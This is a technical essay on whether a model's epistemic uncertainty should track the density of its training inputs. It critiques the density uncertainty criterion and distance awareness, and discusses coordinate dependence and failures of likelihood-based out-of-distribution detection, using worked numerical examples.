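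$$\mathrm{Var}_{q(\theta)}[f(x;\theta)]\propto E(x)\quad\text{for all }x .$$

The left-hand side is the variance of the function value, so it leaves out noise in the outcome. The constant of proportionality can be any positive number, but it must be the same at every input. The constraint is pointwise, so it must hold at every possible input, however far from the training data.

Improbable inputs would be more uncertain than probable ones if the variance simply rose whenever the energy did. The criterion is stricter and requires the variance to be proportional to the energy. At inputs with energies 1, 2 and 4, variances of 0.1, 0.11 and 5 would meet the weaker, monotone condition, but the criterion requires variances in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4. A Gaussian process with a Sobolev kernel meets the monotone condition where data are plentiful, but its variance is not proportional to the true energy.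 A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel cannot satisfy the criterion over the whole real line, because its variance never exceeds the prior variance, while every energy on the real line is unbounded. If an energy were bounded above, the density would stay above some positive constant and could not integrate to 1.

Researchers usually test for a looser relationship between uncertainty and density. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) computes the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict the other, and calls the mutual information between uncertainty and density the "Density Uncertainty Criterion". Mutual information doesn't show the direction of the relationship, so a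 model that was most certain where data were scarcest could also score well. The paper therefore checks the direction separately, on plots.

Whether a network's variance meets the criterion also depends on the energy model. For the training inputs spread evenly over $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$, the true energy is constant on the two intervals and infinite between them. No finite variance is proportional to that energy, so any usable energy model has to smooth it. A single Gaussian fitted to these inputs has its lowest energy at 0, in the middle of the gap, so the variance must be smallest there to meet the criterion. With a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each interval, the energy peaks at 0, so the variance must peak there too.

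### Distance awareness

A related property, distance awareness, refers to distance instead of density. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) calls a model distance aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance between $x$ and the training inputs. The distance must suit the data. For sentences, the paper suggests using similarity of meaning instead of the number of words that differ.

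Taken literally, the definition fails between clusters. If half the training inputs are at $-3$ and half at $3$, the average distance to them is 3 at both clusters and at every point between them, so a distance-aware model would have to be as certain in the gap as at the data. Liu and colleagues give the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as a classic example of a distance-aware model, but with these training inputs and a length scale of 1, its variance was 1.00 in the gap at 0 and 0.09 at the cluster at 3.

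Distance to the *nearest* training input avoids this problem. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) uses this distance to define a score called sampled distance-awareness. The score is the share of randomly chosen test points at which a small step directly away from the nearest reference input does not lower the uncertainty. A method whose uncertainty was unrelated to distance would score about 50%.

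| Method | Two-dimensional test | Face images, reduced to 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |
| Ensembles of spline networks | 45% and 53% | 52% and 50% |
| Error bounds for spline networks | 84% and 87% | 96% and 96% |
| The same bounds, corrected | 99.5% and 99.8% | 99.9% and 98.4% |

The error bounds in the third row add up a separate term for each coordinate, which makes them misleading. With reference inputs at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the summed interpolation error is also zero at $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, which are not reference inputs. Ataei and colleagues correct the bounds by adding a floor that rises with distance from the nearest reference input.

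The score measures only whether uncertainty rises, so an increase of one part in a million counts as much as a doubling. The reference inputs are also only a selection of the training inputs. In the two-dimensional test they are five of 1,000, so a point right beside one of the other 995 can still count as far from the data.

Distance to the nearest input and density differ most clearly when some places hold more data than others. Suppose 18 training inputs lie at $-3$ and two at $3$. The distance to the nearest input is zero at both clusters. However, a Gaussian process with a short length scale and prior and noise variances of 1 has an epistemic variance of $1/19\approx0.05$ at the larger cluster and $1/3\approx0.33$ at the smaller. The distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour reflects how many inputs are nearby. If that distance is $r$, a standard estimate of the density from $n$ inputs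 in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $k/(n r^d)$. *LOCUS* (2026) uses the $k$-th-neighbour distance in this way, with a suggested $k=50$, to make its bounds on prediction error more conservative where data are scarce.

### Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Calibration, the match between stated uncertainty and actual errors, is separate from tracking density. As Liu and colleagues point out, a classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, although its uncertainty is the same at every input. A model can also track density without being calibrated. If a model satisfies the density uncertainty criterion, it still does when every variance is multiplied by a hundred, which makes the error bars ten times as wide. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference* notes that its correlation score can likewise be high for a model that underestimates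 its uncertainty everywhere.

OOD detection and the criterion can both use an energy, but Park and Blei treat it differently in each. For detection, they take the average energy $\mu$ of familiar held-out inputs and score a new input by $|E(x)-\mu|^2$. Inputs with unusually low energy then look suspicious, even though they have the lowest variance under the criterion.

### The additive constant

A density determines its energy only up to an additive constant. If two inputs have energies 1 and 4, the criterion gives the second four times the variance of the first. Adding 10 to the energy everywhere leaves the normalised density unchanged, but the energies become 11 and 14, and the variance ratio falls to 1.27. Adding 1,000 instead gives a ratio of 1.003, so the two variances are nearly equal. Requiring $E(x)\ge0$ sets a lower limit on the constant but no upper limit.

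Even a change of units can alter the ratio between two energies. Density per centimetre is a hundredth of density per metre, so if the energy is the full negative log density, switching from metres to centimetres adds $\log100\approx4.6$ to it. Energies of 1 and 4 become 5.6 and 8.6, and their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5. The Gaussian energy $\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ avoids this because it omits the normalising constant. But it is zero at the Gaussian's centre, so the criterion requires complete certainty about the function there.

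Park and Blei's own network layer has variance $\gamma E(x)+\beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both learned. They count this as satisfying the criterion because the energy can absorb $\beta$. On that reading, the criterion no longer determines the ratio of two variances. It requires only that differences in variance be proportional to differences in log density. Each halving of the density then adds the same amount to the variance, and that amount can be arbitrarily small.

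### The amount of data

A density integrates to 1 whether it describes twenty inputs or twenty million, but epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. *SEVI* (2026) shows this with a learning system for robots. The researchers collected 200 failed trajectories covering the same region and trained the system's uncertainty estimator on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. Epistemic uncertainty on 50 held-out trajectories fell consistently as the training set grew.

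In Bayesian linear regression, the sample size appears in the factor $2/(\beta N)$ in front of the energy. The criterion leaves this factor free, so a model whose variance never shrank at all would still satisfy it. Nor is it always enough to choose one factor for each sample size. Consider the Gaussian process with an exponential kernel, whose variance in one dimension is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+2np(x)}$ when the length scale and noise variance are 1. Compare a place where the density is 1 with another where it is 0.01:

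| Training inputs | Variance where $p=1$ | Variance where $p=0.01$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.071 | 10 |

The densities are the same in both rows, but the ratio is smaller with ten inputs because the variance at the sparse place is still close to its prior value of 1. The variance depends on the product $np(x)$, not on the density $p(x)$ alone.

### Which density?

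Suppose each input is a droplet with a radius of $x$ millimetres, and the radii have density $p(x)=2x$ between 0 and 1. Someone else could describe the same droplets by cross-sectional area, which is proportional to $x^2$, or by volume, which is proportional to $x^3$. If $z=h(x)$ is the new coordinate, the density changes according to

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|h'(x)|} .$$

| Coordinate | Density in that coordinate | Droplet with $x=0.1$ | Droplet with $x=0.9$ |
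|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

When droplets are measured by radius, the input density is nine times as high at the large droplet as at the small one. The densities are equal when droplets are measured by area, and the density is nine times as high at the small droplet when they are measured by volume. Changing the scale doesn't make any droplet more or less common. About 0.21% of droplets have radii between 0.10 and 0.11, and 1.81% have radii between 0.90 and 0.91. On the volume scale, the first group occupies an interval of length 0.0003 and the second an interval of length 0.025, so the first group is more tightly packed even though it contains fewer droplets.

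Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove how far this can go. Let $s(x)$ be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. If the original density is positive on a convex space, there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals $s(x)$. In one dimension the new coordinate is

$$z(x)=\int_0^x\frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt .$$

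For the droplets, choosing $s(x)=2/(3x)$ makes the integrand $3t^2$ and gives $z=x^3$, the volume coordinate. In higher dimensions, only one coordinate needs to change in this way. Any ranking of the inputs from common to rare is therefore the density ranking in some coordinate system.

Knowing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't determine which inputs have high density. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of two chosen points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian in the original coordinates, they still do in the new ones, but a point near the centre and a point in the tail have swapped densities.

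They also give an example with coloured pixels. Most are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels occupy a thousand times more volume in colour space than the white ones, so the two groups have equal density. A perfect density model therefore does not flag white as unusual.

Particle physicists often use density to search for unexpected events. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in this setting in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*. In two dimensions, they drew background events from a standard Gaussian and signal events from a Gaussian with its mean moved to 1. Two detectors based on density, explicitly or implicitly, picked out the signal reasonably well. Both failed when the researchers replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability under the background distribution, which makes the background uniform.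 After a different change, $\tanh(x+2)$, the detectors preferentially discarded the signal. A classifier trained to separate background events from a mixture of background and signal performed equally well in all three coordinate systems, because it estimates a ratio of two densities, in which the factor $|h'(x)|$ cancels.

Linear changes preserve the ranking because they multiply every density by the same number. In the criterion, they add another constant to the energy.

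### Why exact posterior variance does not change

Relabelling has no effect on a Bayesian posterior if the prior over functions is carried along. Let $f$ be a function of the radius and define $g(z)=f(h^{-1}(z))$, which gives the same prediction for the same droplet. For a Gaussian process, the corresponding kernel is

$$\tilde k(z,z')=k\big(h^{-1}(z),h^{-1}(z')\big).$$

Every kernel value between two droplets is the same as before. The variance formula contains only kernel values and the noise variance, so the variance at each droplet is the same too.

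Therefore, no fixed function of density can equal the exact variance in all coordinates. In the area coordinate, the droplets' density is 1 everywhere, so any function of density would give every droplet the same variance. But the posterior variance generally differs between droplets, and the change to area leaves those differences unchanged.

The Christoffel-function theorem can still express variance as a power of density because it assumes a translation-invariant kernel, one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Such a kernel describes functions that are equally variable everywhere along the chosen coordinate. If the kernel depends only on differences in radius, the carried-along kernel $\tilde k$ does not depend only on differences in volume, so the theorem applies to radius and not to volume. Choosing a translation-invariant kernel therefore also means choosing the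 coordinate in which it is translation-invariant.

The choice between radius and volume can reverse which inputs have the higher variance. For the exponential kernel, the variance in large samples is proportional to $p^{-1/2}$. The variance at $x=0.1$ is three times that at $x=0.9$ if the kernel is translation-invariant in radius, but a third of it if the kernel is translation-invariant in volume. The two kernels represent different beliefs about the droplets. Under the second, droplets with radii of 0.10 and 0.11 are almost the same because their volumes hardly differ, so the outcomes of many small droplets can be pooled to estimate one value. In both cases, the variance depends on how many training inputs lie within the range over which the function stays roughly constant, and that number does not depend on the labels.

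### High dimensions

In many dimensions, inputs can almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions has energy $E(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. The squared length of a sample averages 100, so the average energy is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. The origin has energy 0, and its density is $e^{50}$ times that of a typical sample, yet fewer than one sample in 100,000 has an energy below 25. Density falls with distance from the origin, but the volume at each distance grows so fast that nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius 10.

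In information theory, the *typical set* is the region that contains nearly all the probability. Its members have an energy close to the average. Le Lan and Dinh describe detectors that use this idea to flag inputs whose energy is too low or too high. Park and Blei's detection score works the same way, so it would mark the origin as extremely unusual, but their criterion would give the origin zero variance.

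Low variance at the origin can be justified. Two independent samples are about 14 units apart, but each is only about 10 units from the origin, so the origin is closer to every training input than a new sample typically is. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel of length scale 10, a noise variance of 0.1 and 100 training inputs from this distribution has an epistemic variance of about 0.02 at the origin and about 0.5 at a new sample. Under this prior the function changes slowly, so the surrounding training data determine its value at the origin. With a length scale of 1, the variance would be close to its prior value in both places. Whether a model should be uncertain at the origin therefore depends on the prior, even though the origin is an atypical input.

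Typical sets also depend on the choice of coordinates. If a change of coordinates makes the distribution uniform, every point has the same energy and none is atypical.

### The failure of image density models

Density models can fail to recognise unfamiliar images because they sometimes assign them higher density than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Other researchers found the same with other pairs of datasets. Similar failures occur with brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a density model assigned a higher likelihood to artificially smoothed signals than to real ones,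 and also assigned a high likelihood to segments with completely flat channels.

The inputs with inflated density tend to be simple. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the failure through entropy. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $p_\theta$ the fitted model. The average log density of familiar inputs minus that of foreign inputs is

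$$H(Q)-H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a distribution's average energy under its own density. A good model makes the last term small, and the third term is large if $Q$ is truly foreign. But when the foreign images are simple, $H(Q)$ can be so far below $H(P)$ that the total is negative. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that raising the entropy of the foreign inputs improved detection across ten pairs of datasets. The two divergences are the same in all coordinates but the entropies are not, so whether the total is negative depends on the coordinates.

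Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a model never generates the images to which it assigns such high density because those images occupy a tiny volume, so their total probability is almost zero. In their illustration, most of the probability lies in a thin, flat sheet in three dimensions and a small share in a thin rod elsewhere. If the sheet measures 1 × 1 × 0.001 units, the rod measures 1 × 0.001 × 0.001 units, and the rod has 1% of the probability, the density at the centre of the rod is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet. Simple images resemble the rod because they vary in fewer ways.

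Ordinary photographs show the same pattern within one dataset. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes a broad spread of energies in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with sparse, simple scenes at the low end and densely textured ones at the high end. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) computed log densities for 50,000 ImageNet test images and found a separate peak at high density, made up of greyscale images. Greyscale images have three equal colour values at each pixel, so they occupy a much thinner region than colour images. If a classifier's variance followed this energy, it would be lower for a greyscale photograph than for its colour original, even if the classifier had seen few greyscale images in training.

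Researchers still dispute how much of the failure is due to the true density and how much to poor estimates of it. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame the gap between density and typicality, others estimation error, and others the models' sensitivity to low-level features that many datasets share. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that their estimated log densities did not depend on which particular images they trained the models on. This result is consistent with accurate estimates, but also with a bias that all the models share.

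Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, provide strong evidence of such a bias. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model, then retrained some of the models on a single complex image, the one the original models had given the lowest density. Two of the three retrained model types still ranked the test images in nearly the same order, with simple images first. Rank correlations with the original order were 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, which predicts pixels one after another, and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow, which maps images invertibly to Gaussian noise. The correlation was only 0.13 for the third, PixelCNN++, although that model kept its order when trained on the most complex tenth of the images. The iGPT and Glow rankings therefore cannot come mainly from the density of the training images.

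Glow's log density is the sum of the log density of the Gaussian noise and the logarithm of the local change in volume. Lu and colleagues found that the total had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the volume term and 0.59 with the noise term. They also tested the 2018 paper's explanation, that the failure came from the lower pixel variance of the house numbers. Adding a little noise to the house numbers raised their variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but it moved them below CIFAR-10 in the ranking. Lu and colleagues do not establish why simple images receive higher densities.

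Better density models have not solved the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared models of various sizes trained on photographs of faces and found no strong association between how well a model fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. In a simpler Gaussian model, making the fit worse improved detection steadily.

### Choosing the coordinates on purpose

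Le Lan and Dinh base their objection on the principle that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, whether an input is judged anomalous should not depend on how someone chose to describe it. This seems right for classification, because with enough data a model can learn the correct labels under any description. But epistemic uncertainty exists because data are limited, and where there are no data, a model has to rely on assumptions about how the function behaves. A Bayesian makes those assumptions in the prior. If the prior treats equal differences in radius as equally important, an analyst who believes it has a reason to treat density per millimetre of radius as the relevant density.

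Researchers sometimes choose a representation for this reason. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) estimates density for points in three-dimensional laser scans of terrain, using features of each point's local geometry. It deliberately leaves out absolute position, which would have made every point in a new area seem unfamiliar, even if the shapes there were ordinary. This assumes that a surface means the same thing wherever it is. Liu and colleagues rely on a similar judgement when they ask for a suitable distance. Features that a network has learned are another possible representation.

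This defence works only if there are reasons for choosing the representation. Raw pixel values depend on camera settings, compression and resizing, and equal differences in them do not correspond to equal differences in what a picture shows. The criterion can be stated equally well in any coordinates, so it gives no basis for choosing a representation.

Another option is to divide the density by a second density, $p_{\mathrm{background}}(x)$, that describes where unfamiliar inputs are likely to fall. The ratio $p(x)/p_{\mathrm{background}}(x)$ is the same in every coordinate system, but someone has to specify the background. Using $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming a uniform background. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed.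 For the droplets, a distribution that is uniform in radius is not uniform in volume, so the assumption depends on which of the two is used.

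## The argument for the principle, premise by premise

A well-chosen representation settles which density to use, but not why variance should follow it. Park and Blei motivate their criterion with the example of linear regression. Other researchers treat the link as a general fact, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists it among the basic properties of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

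1. Epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$ is a lack of information about the function's value at $x$.
2. That information comes from training examples near $x$.
3. The input density at $x$ measures how many such examples there are.
4. So epistemic variance should fall as density rises.

The conclusion is weaker than the density uncertainty criterion, which requires the variance to be proportional to an energy, so any objection that defeats the conclusion also defeats the criterion.

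### Premise 1: missing information

For a Gaussian process, premise 1 has an exact form. Let $I(x)$ be the mutual information between the training outcomes and the function value at $x$, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The epistemic variance is then

$$k(x,x)\,e^{-2I(x)} .$$

Each additional nat of information divides the variance by about 7.4. But the posterior variance also depends on the prior variance $k(x,x)$, so equal information at two inputs can leave unequal variances. For the infinitely wide ReLU network on two clusters in the plane, the prior variance was 3.5 at each cluster centre and 1.5 at the origin. The posterior variances at a cluster centre and the origin are therefore equal only if the outcomes provide 0.42 nats more about the value at the cluster centre.

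A model can also lack information about the function without its decision being doubtful. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) measures a classifier's epistemic uncertainty by its excess risk, which is its probability of error minus that of the best possible classifier. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.95 at some input and the model estimates 0.75. The estimate is off by 0.2, but class 1 is the most likely class either way, so the excess risk is zero.

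Premise 1 is hard to dispute if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the variance of the function value. But high variance then means only that the value is poorly known, which may not matter to someone who needs just the most probable class.

### Premise 2: nearby examples

The robot experiment in *SEVI* gives direct evidence that nearby examples reduce uncertainty. Premise 2 also implies that distant examples contribute little, but the researchers did not test this, since they added no data from elsewhere.

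In the thought experiment with two possible functions, which Henning and colleagues introduced and D'Angelo and Henning later developed, distant examples contribute just as much as nearby ones. Call the functions $g$ and $h$, and suppose the data come from $g$. If $\pi$ is the posterior probability of $g$, the epistemic variance at $x$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(g(x)-h(x)\big)^2 .$$

The training data affect only $\pi$, a single number that applies to all inputs, so they can't change the ratio between the variances at two inputs. Suppose the two functions differ by 1 everywhere and start out equally probable, and the noise variance is 1. After 20 examples, the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1 in favour of $g$, and the variance is about 0.000045 at every input. The variance at $x=1{,}000$ would fall just as far even if all 20 examples were at $x=3$.

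Unlike a model with only two possible functions, a neural network can represent a huge range of functions, many of which agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge this contrast, but they doubt that a large range is enough, and their results with ReLU networks support that doubt.

A better reply is that the model class may be wrong. The thought experiment assumes that one of the two functions is correct, and training examples can test that assumption only where they fall. Suppose a modeller gives a probability of 1% to a third possibility, in which the function matches $g$ where there are data but typically differs from it by 3 units elsewhere. The data can't rule this out, and it adds about $0.01\times9=0.09$ to the variance away from the data, some 2,000 times the variance from the original two functions. Doubt about the model class is therefore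 a good reason for more uncertainty in regions without data. However, accounting for that doubt means widening the prior, and the modeller still has to decide how far and in what ways the function might differ from $g$.

Sometimes there are good reasons to trust a restrictive prior. D'Angelo and Henning drew 35 training inputs uniformly from $[0,12.5]$, about two periods of a sine wave, and used noisy values of the sine as outcomes. They fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and another with a periodic kernel, which allows only functions that repeat.

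| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Test mean squared error | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 ± 0.5 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |

The marginal likelihood is the probability density that a model gives to the observed outcomes before it has seen them. A difference of 4.1 in its logarithm means the outcomes were about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. This is stronger evidence than the test errors, whose ranges overlap.

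Outside the training range, the periodic model's variance does not track the density of the training inputs. If the period is $2\pi$, inputs 100 and 5.75 are 15 periods apart, so the function must have the same value at both. The variance at 100 is therefore the same as at 5.75, which is in the middle of the data. With the RBF kernel, the variance at 100 is the prior variance.

The test error is weak evidence about which variance is right at 100. Far from the data, the RBF model's prediction returns to zero, which would give an average squared error of about 0.5 on a sine wave. The error of 0.029 must therefore have been measured mostly on inputs in or near the training range. The periodic model's confidence at 100 is justified only if the pattern continues.

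D'Angelo and Henning see a general trade-off between a low limit on a model's expected error and high variance away from the training data. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on expected error that holds with high probability. The limit rises with the error on the training data and with the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A narrow prior that already contains the right functions keeps the divergence small, but high variance away from the data requires a prior that allows many different functions there.

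Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the trade-off is not universal. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 5 classified 99.45% of test digits correctly, with a spread of 0.55 points across the pairs of digits. An infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer classified 98.86% correctly, with a spread of 1.01 points. In this case there was no known structure to lose by using the RBF kernel, and relying on distance did not reduce accuracy.

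The direction in which an input departs from the data can matter as much as the distance. For classification, *JUCAL* (2026) suggests less uncertainty for an input that continues a trend in the data than for one equally far away in a perpendicular direction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) describes a related case, a logistic regression in which one of two features hardly varies during training. That feature's coefficient is then almost impossible to separate from the intercept, so a new value of the feature makes the prediction very uncertain. A fitted Gaussian density handles this case well because it falls fastest in the direction in which the training inputs vary least. It would not capture a continuing trend, which depends on the outcomes.

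### What a cautious default costs

Researchers rarely know of a structure like periodicity in the problems they use deep networks for. This suggests a more modest defence of premise 2, that density is a cautious default when nothing better is known.

The negative log-likelihood gives some support to caution. If a Gaussian prediction's stated variance is $r$ times the actual mean squared error, its expected score is worse than the best possible by

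$$\tfrac12\left(\ln r+\tfrac1r-1\right).$$

A variance ten times too large lowers the expected score by 0.70, and one ten times too small lowers it by 3.35. For a factor of 100, the reductions are 1.8 and 47. Suppose a modeller must choose between a small variance, correct if some structure continues beyond the data, and one ten times larger, correct if that structure fails. The larger variance has the better expected score whenever the chance of failure is above about 17%.

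Caution has other drawbacks that this score doesn't measure. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person would refer every input beyond the training range, even if the function there is well understood. If researchers take new measurements where the variance is highest, they may measure values that the existing data already determine.

The default is also cautious only where data are sparse. The density uncertainty criterion requires relatively low variance wherever density is high, even if the function is not well known there. This is a risk if the number of nearby examples is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them.

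### Premise 3: density as a count

Density does measure how many examples are nearby, since $n\,p(x)$ is the expected number per unit of volume. Kotelevskii and colleagues connect this number to classification error. They estimate $\eta(x)$, the probability of class 1 at $x$, by a weighted average of nearby labels, so the variance of the estimate follows the reciprocal law for local averages:

$$\tau^2(x)=\frac{C}{n}\,\frac{\eta(x)\,(1-\eta(x))}{p(x)} ,$$

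where $C$ depends on the weighting function and its width. This is the strongest formal support for the argument, because the variance really does fall as density rises. But the numerator, the variance of a single label at $x$, can differ between inputs with the same density.

Classification offers a clear case in which examples carry unequal amounts of information. In an appendix, Park and Blei apply the Laplace approximation to logistic regression. If $s_i$ is the model's probability of class 1 at training input $x_i$, the inverse of the posterior covariance is

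$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(1-s_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\alpha I .$$

In linear regression, every example had the same weight $\beta$. Here the weight is 0.25 when the two classes are equally probable and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 0.99. It takes about 25 of these near-certain examples to match one at the decision boundary, because a label that was already nearly certain provides little information about the model's parameters.

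Park and Blei conclude that Bayesian classification also relies on a density model of the inputs, but a weighted one. They still use the unweighted density in their network layers, for two reasons. First, they argue that weighting can distort the estimate of the input density. Second, they argue that they don't need weighting to make better use of the Gaussian model's limited capacity, because the uncertainty can become more complex as a network gains layers. In the first argument, they assume that the variance should follow the input density, which is the point at issue. In the second, they treat the weights as a way to save capacity, although in the posterior the weights measure how informative each example is.

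Whether near-certain labels leave more or less uncertainty depends on the scale. Logistic regression works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, while Kotelevskii and colleagues work with probabilities. Suppose 1,000 examples lie so close to an input that they all share the same class probability, and someone estimates it from the labels:

| True probability of class 1 | Typical error in the probability | Typical error in the log-odds |
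|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.32 |

Both rows have the same number of examples. The error is five times as large at the first input on the probability scale, but five times as large at the second on the log-odds scale. So even an exact count of nearby examples does not determine which input is more uncertain.

Unequal noise has a similar effect in regression, where an example with four times the noise variance gets a quarter of the weight. Slavutsky and Blei tested several methods on data from a straight line, with noise that grew with the input. They drew training inputs uniformly from $[0,0.5]$ and test inputs from $[0,1]$. The density was constant over the training range, so it did not reflect the changing noise. Park and Blei's density layers predicted the line better than two other distance-based methods but overestimated the uncertainty.

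### Data near a decision boundary

Slavutsky and Blei also argue that where the examples lie relative to the decision boundary can matter more than how many there are. They consider a logistic regression with one input, tested across that input's whole range. A model trained on examples near the boundary will classify well everywhere, but one trained only on extreme inputs will do badly in the middle, because the boundary could be almost anywhere between the extremes.

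The density principle gives the right result for a model trained on extreme inputs. Training density is low in the middle, so the variance there should be high. But for a model trained on inputs near the class boundary, the principle gives high variance to extreme inputs even though their classes are clear.

That high variance is not exactly a mistake. Suppose the data have fixed the boundary but leave the slope of the log-odds anywhere between 8 and 12:

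| Distance from the boundary | Range of log-odds | Range of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 |

The log-odds are ten times as uncertain at the more distant input, as the density principle would suggest. But the probability is only about a third as uncertain there, and the most probable class is clear at both inputs. Whether the example counts against the principle therefore depends on whether the user needs to know the log-odds, the probability or the class. The example also relies on the logistic form, which guarantees that the class does not change again further out.

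A related experiment by Slavutsky and Blei counts against the way Park and Blei's layers represent density, but not against the principle. Slavutsky and Blei drew 500 training inputs from a distribution on $[0,1]$ that is densest at the two ends, and left out everything between 0.3 and 0.7. The decision boundary was at 0.5, so the correct uncertainty was high in the missing middle and low at the ends. A model whose uncertainty tracked density would have been right, because the density was zero in the middle and highest at the ends. Park and Blei's layers instead gave more variance at the ends than in the middle, and overestimated the variance overall.

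### Dense regions where the function changes quickly

Even plentiful, equally noisy examples can be too few where the function bends sharply. Tosatto, Akrour and Peters (2020), in *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression*, restate a 1969 result by Rosenblatt about local averages. If the weights are Gaussian with width $h$ and the true function is $f$, the average has a systematic error of approximately

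$$h^2\left(\tfrac12 f''(x)+\frac{f'(x)\,p'(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

The first term depends on curvature but not on density. The second depends on how quickly the density changes relative to its level, so it is zero when the inputs are evenly spread.

One of the functions in their simulations is $f(x)=\sin(5x)$. With evenly spread inputs and $h=0.1$, the average at a peak is too low by about 0.12, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples per unit length and a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.017, so a user who relied on the variance would expect an error about a seventh the size of the actual one.

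Tosatto and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that holds at any width, whereas Rosenblatt's formula is accurate only for narrow windows. Their bound requires a limit on how quickly the function can change, which can't be determined from the inputs alone. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes the same difficulty at the peaks and troughs of a sine wave, where high curvature creates epistemic uncertainty even though the training data are fairly dense. The variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't reflect this, because it does not depend on the outcomes.

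More data help if the window can shrink as they arrive. With the best window width at each point and evenly spread inputs, the mean squared error is proportional to $|f''|^{2/5}(np)^{-4/5}$. Quadrupling the density therefore offsets a 16-fold increase in curvature. Density still matters at every point, but a region with four times the density and 20 times the curvature of another has a larger error.

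### From the premises to the conclusion

The premises describe what happens at one input when the number of nearby examples changes, but the conclusion compares different inputs. For a single input, the law of total variance implies that another observation can't raise the epistemic variance on average. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, another observation never raises it. This explains the result in *SEVI*, which compared the same region before and after adding data.

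Comparing the uncertainty of two inputs by their density requires everything else to be equal, and often it isn't. Suppose one input has a class probability $\eta$ of 0.99 and a density $p$ of 0.1, and another has a class probability of 0.5 and a density of 1. In the formula of Kotelevskii and colleagues, the ratio $\eta(1-\eta)/p$ is 0.099 for the rare input and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare input's class probability is better known even though its density is ten times lower. On the log-odds scale, the order reverses and the common input's value is better known.

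Common inputs can also be hard to predict because their outcomes are noisy. That difficulty is mostly aleatoric, and the argument doesn't cover it. Sharp curvature in a dense region is a more serious problem for the argument, because more data would reduce the resulting error.

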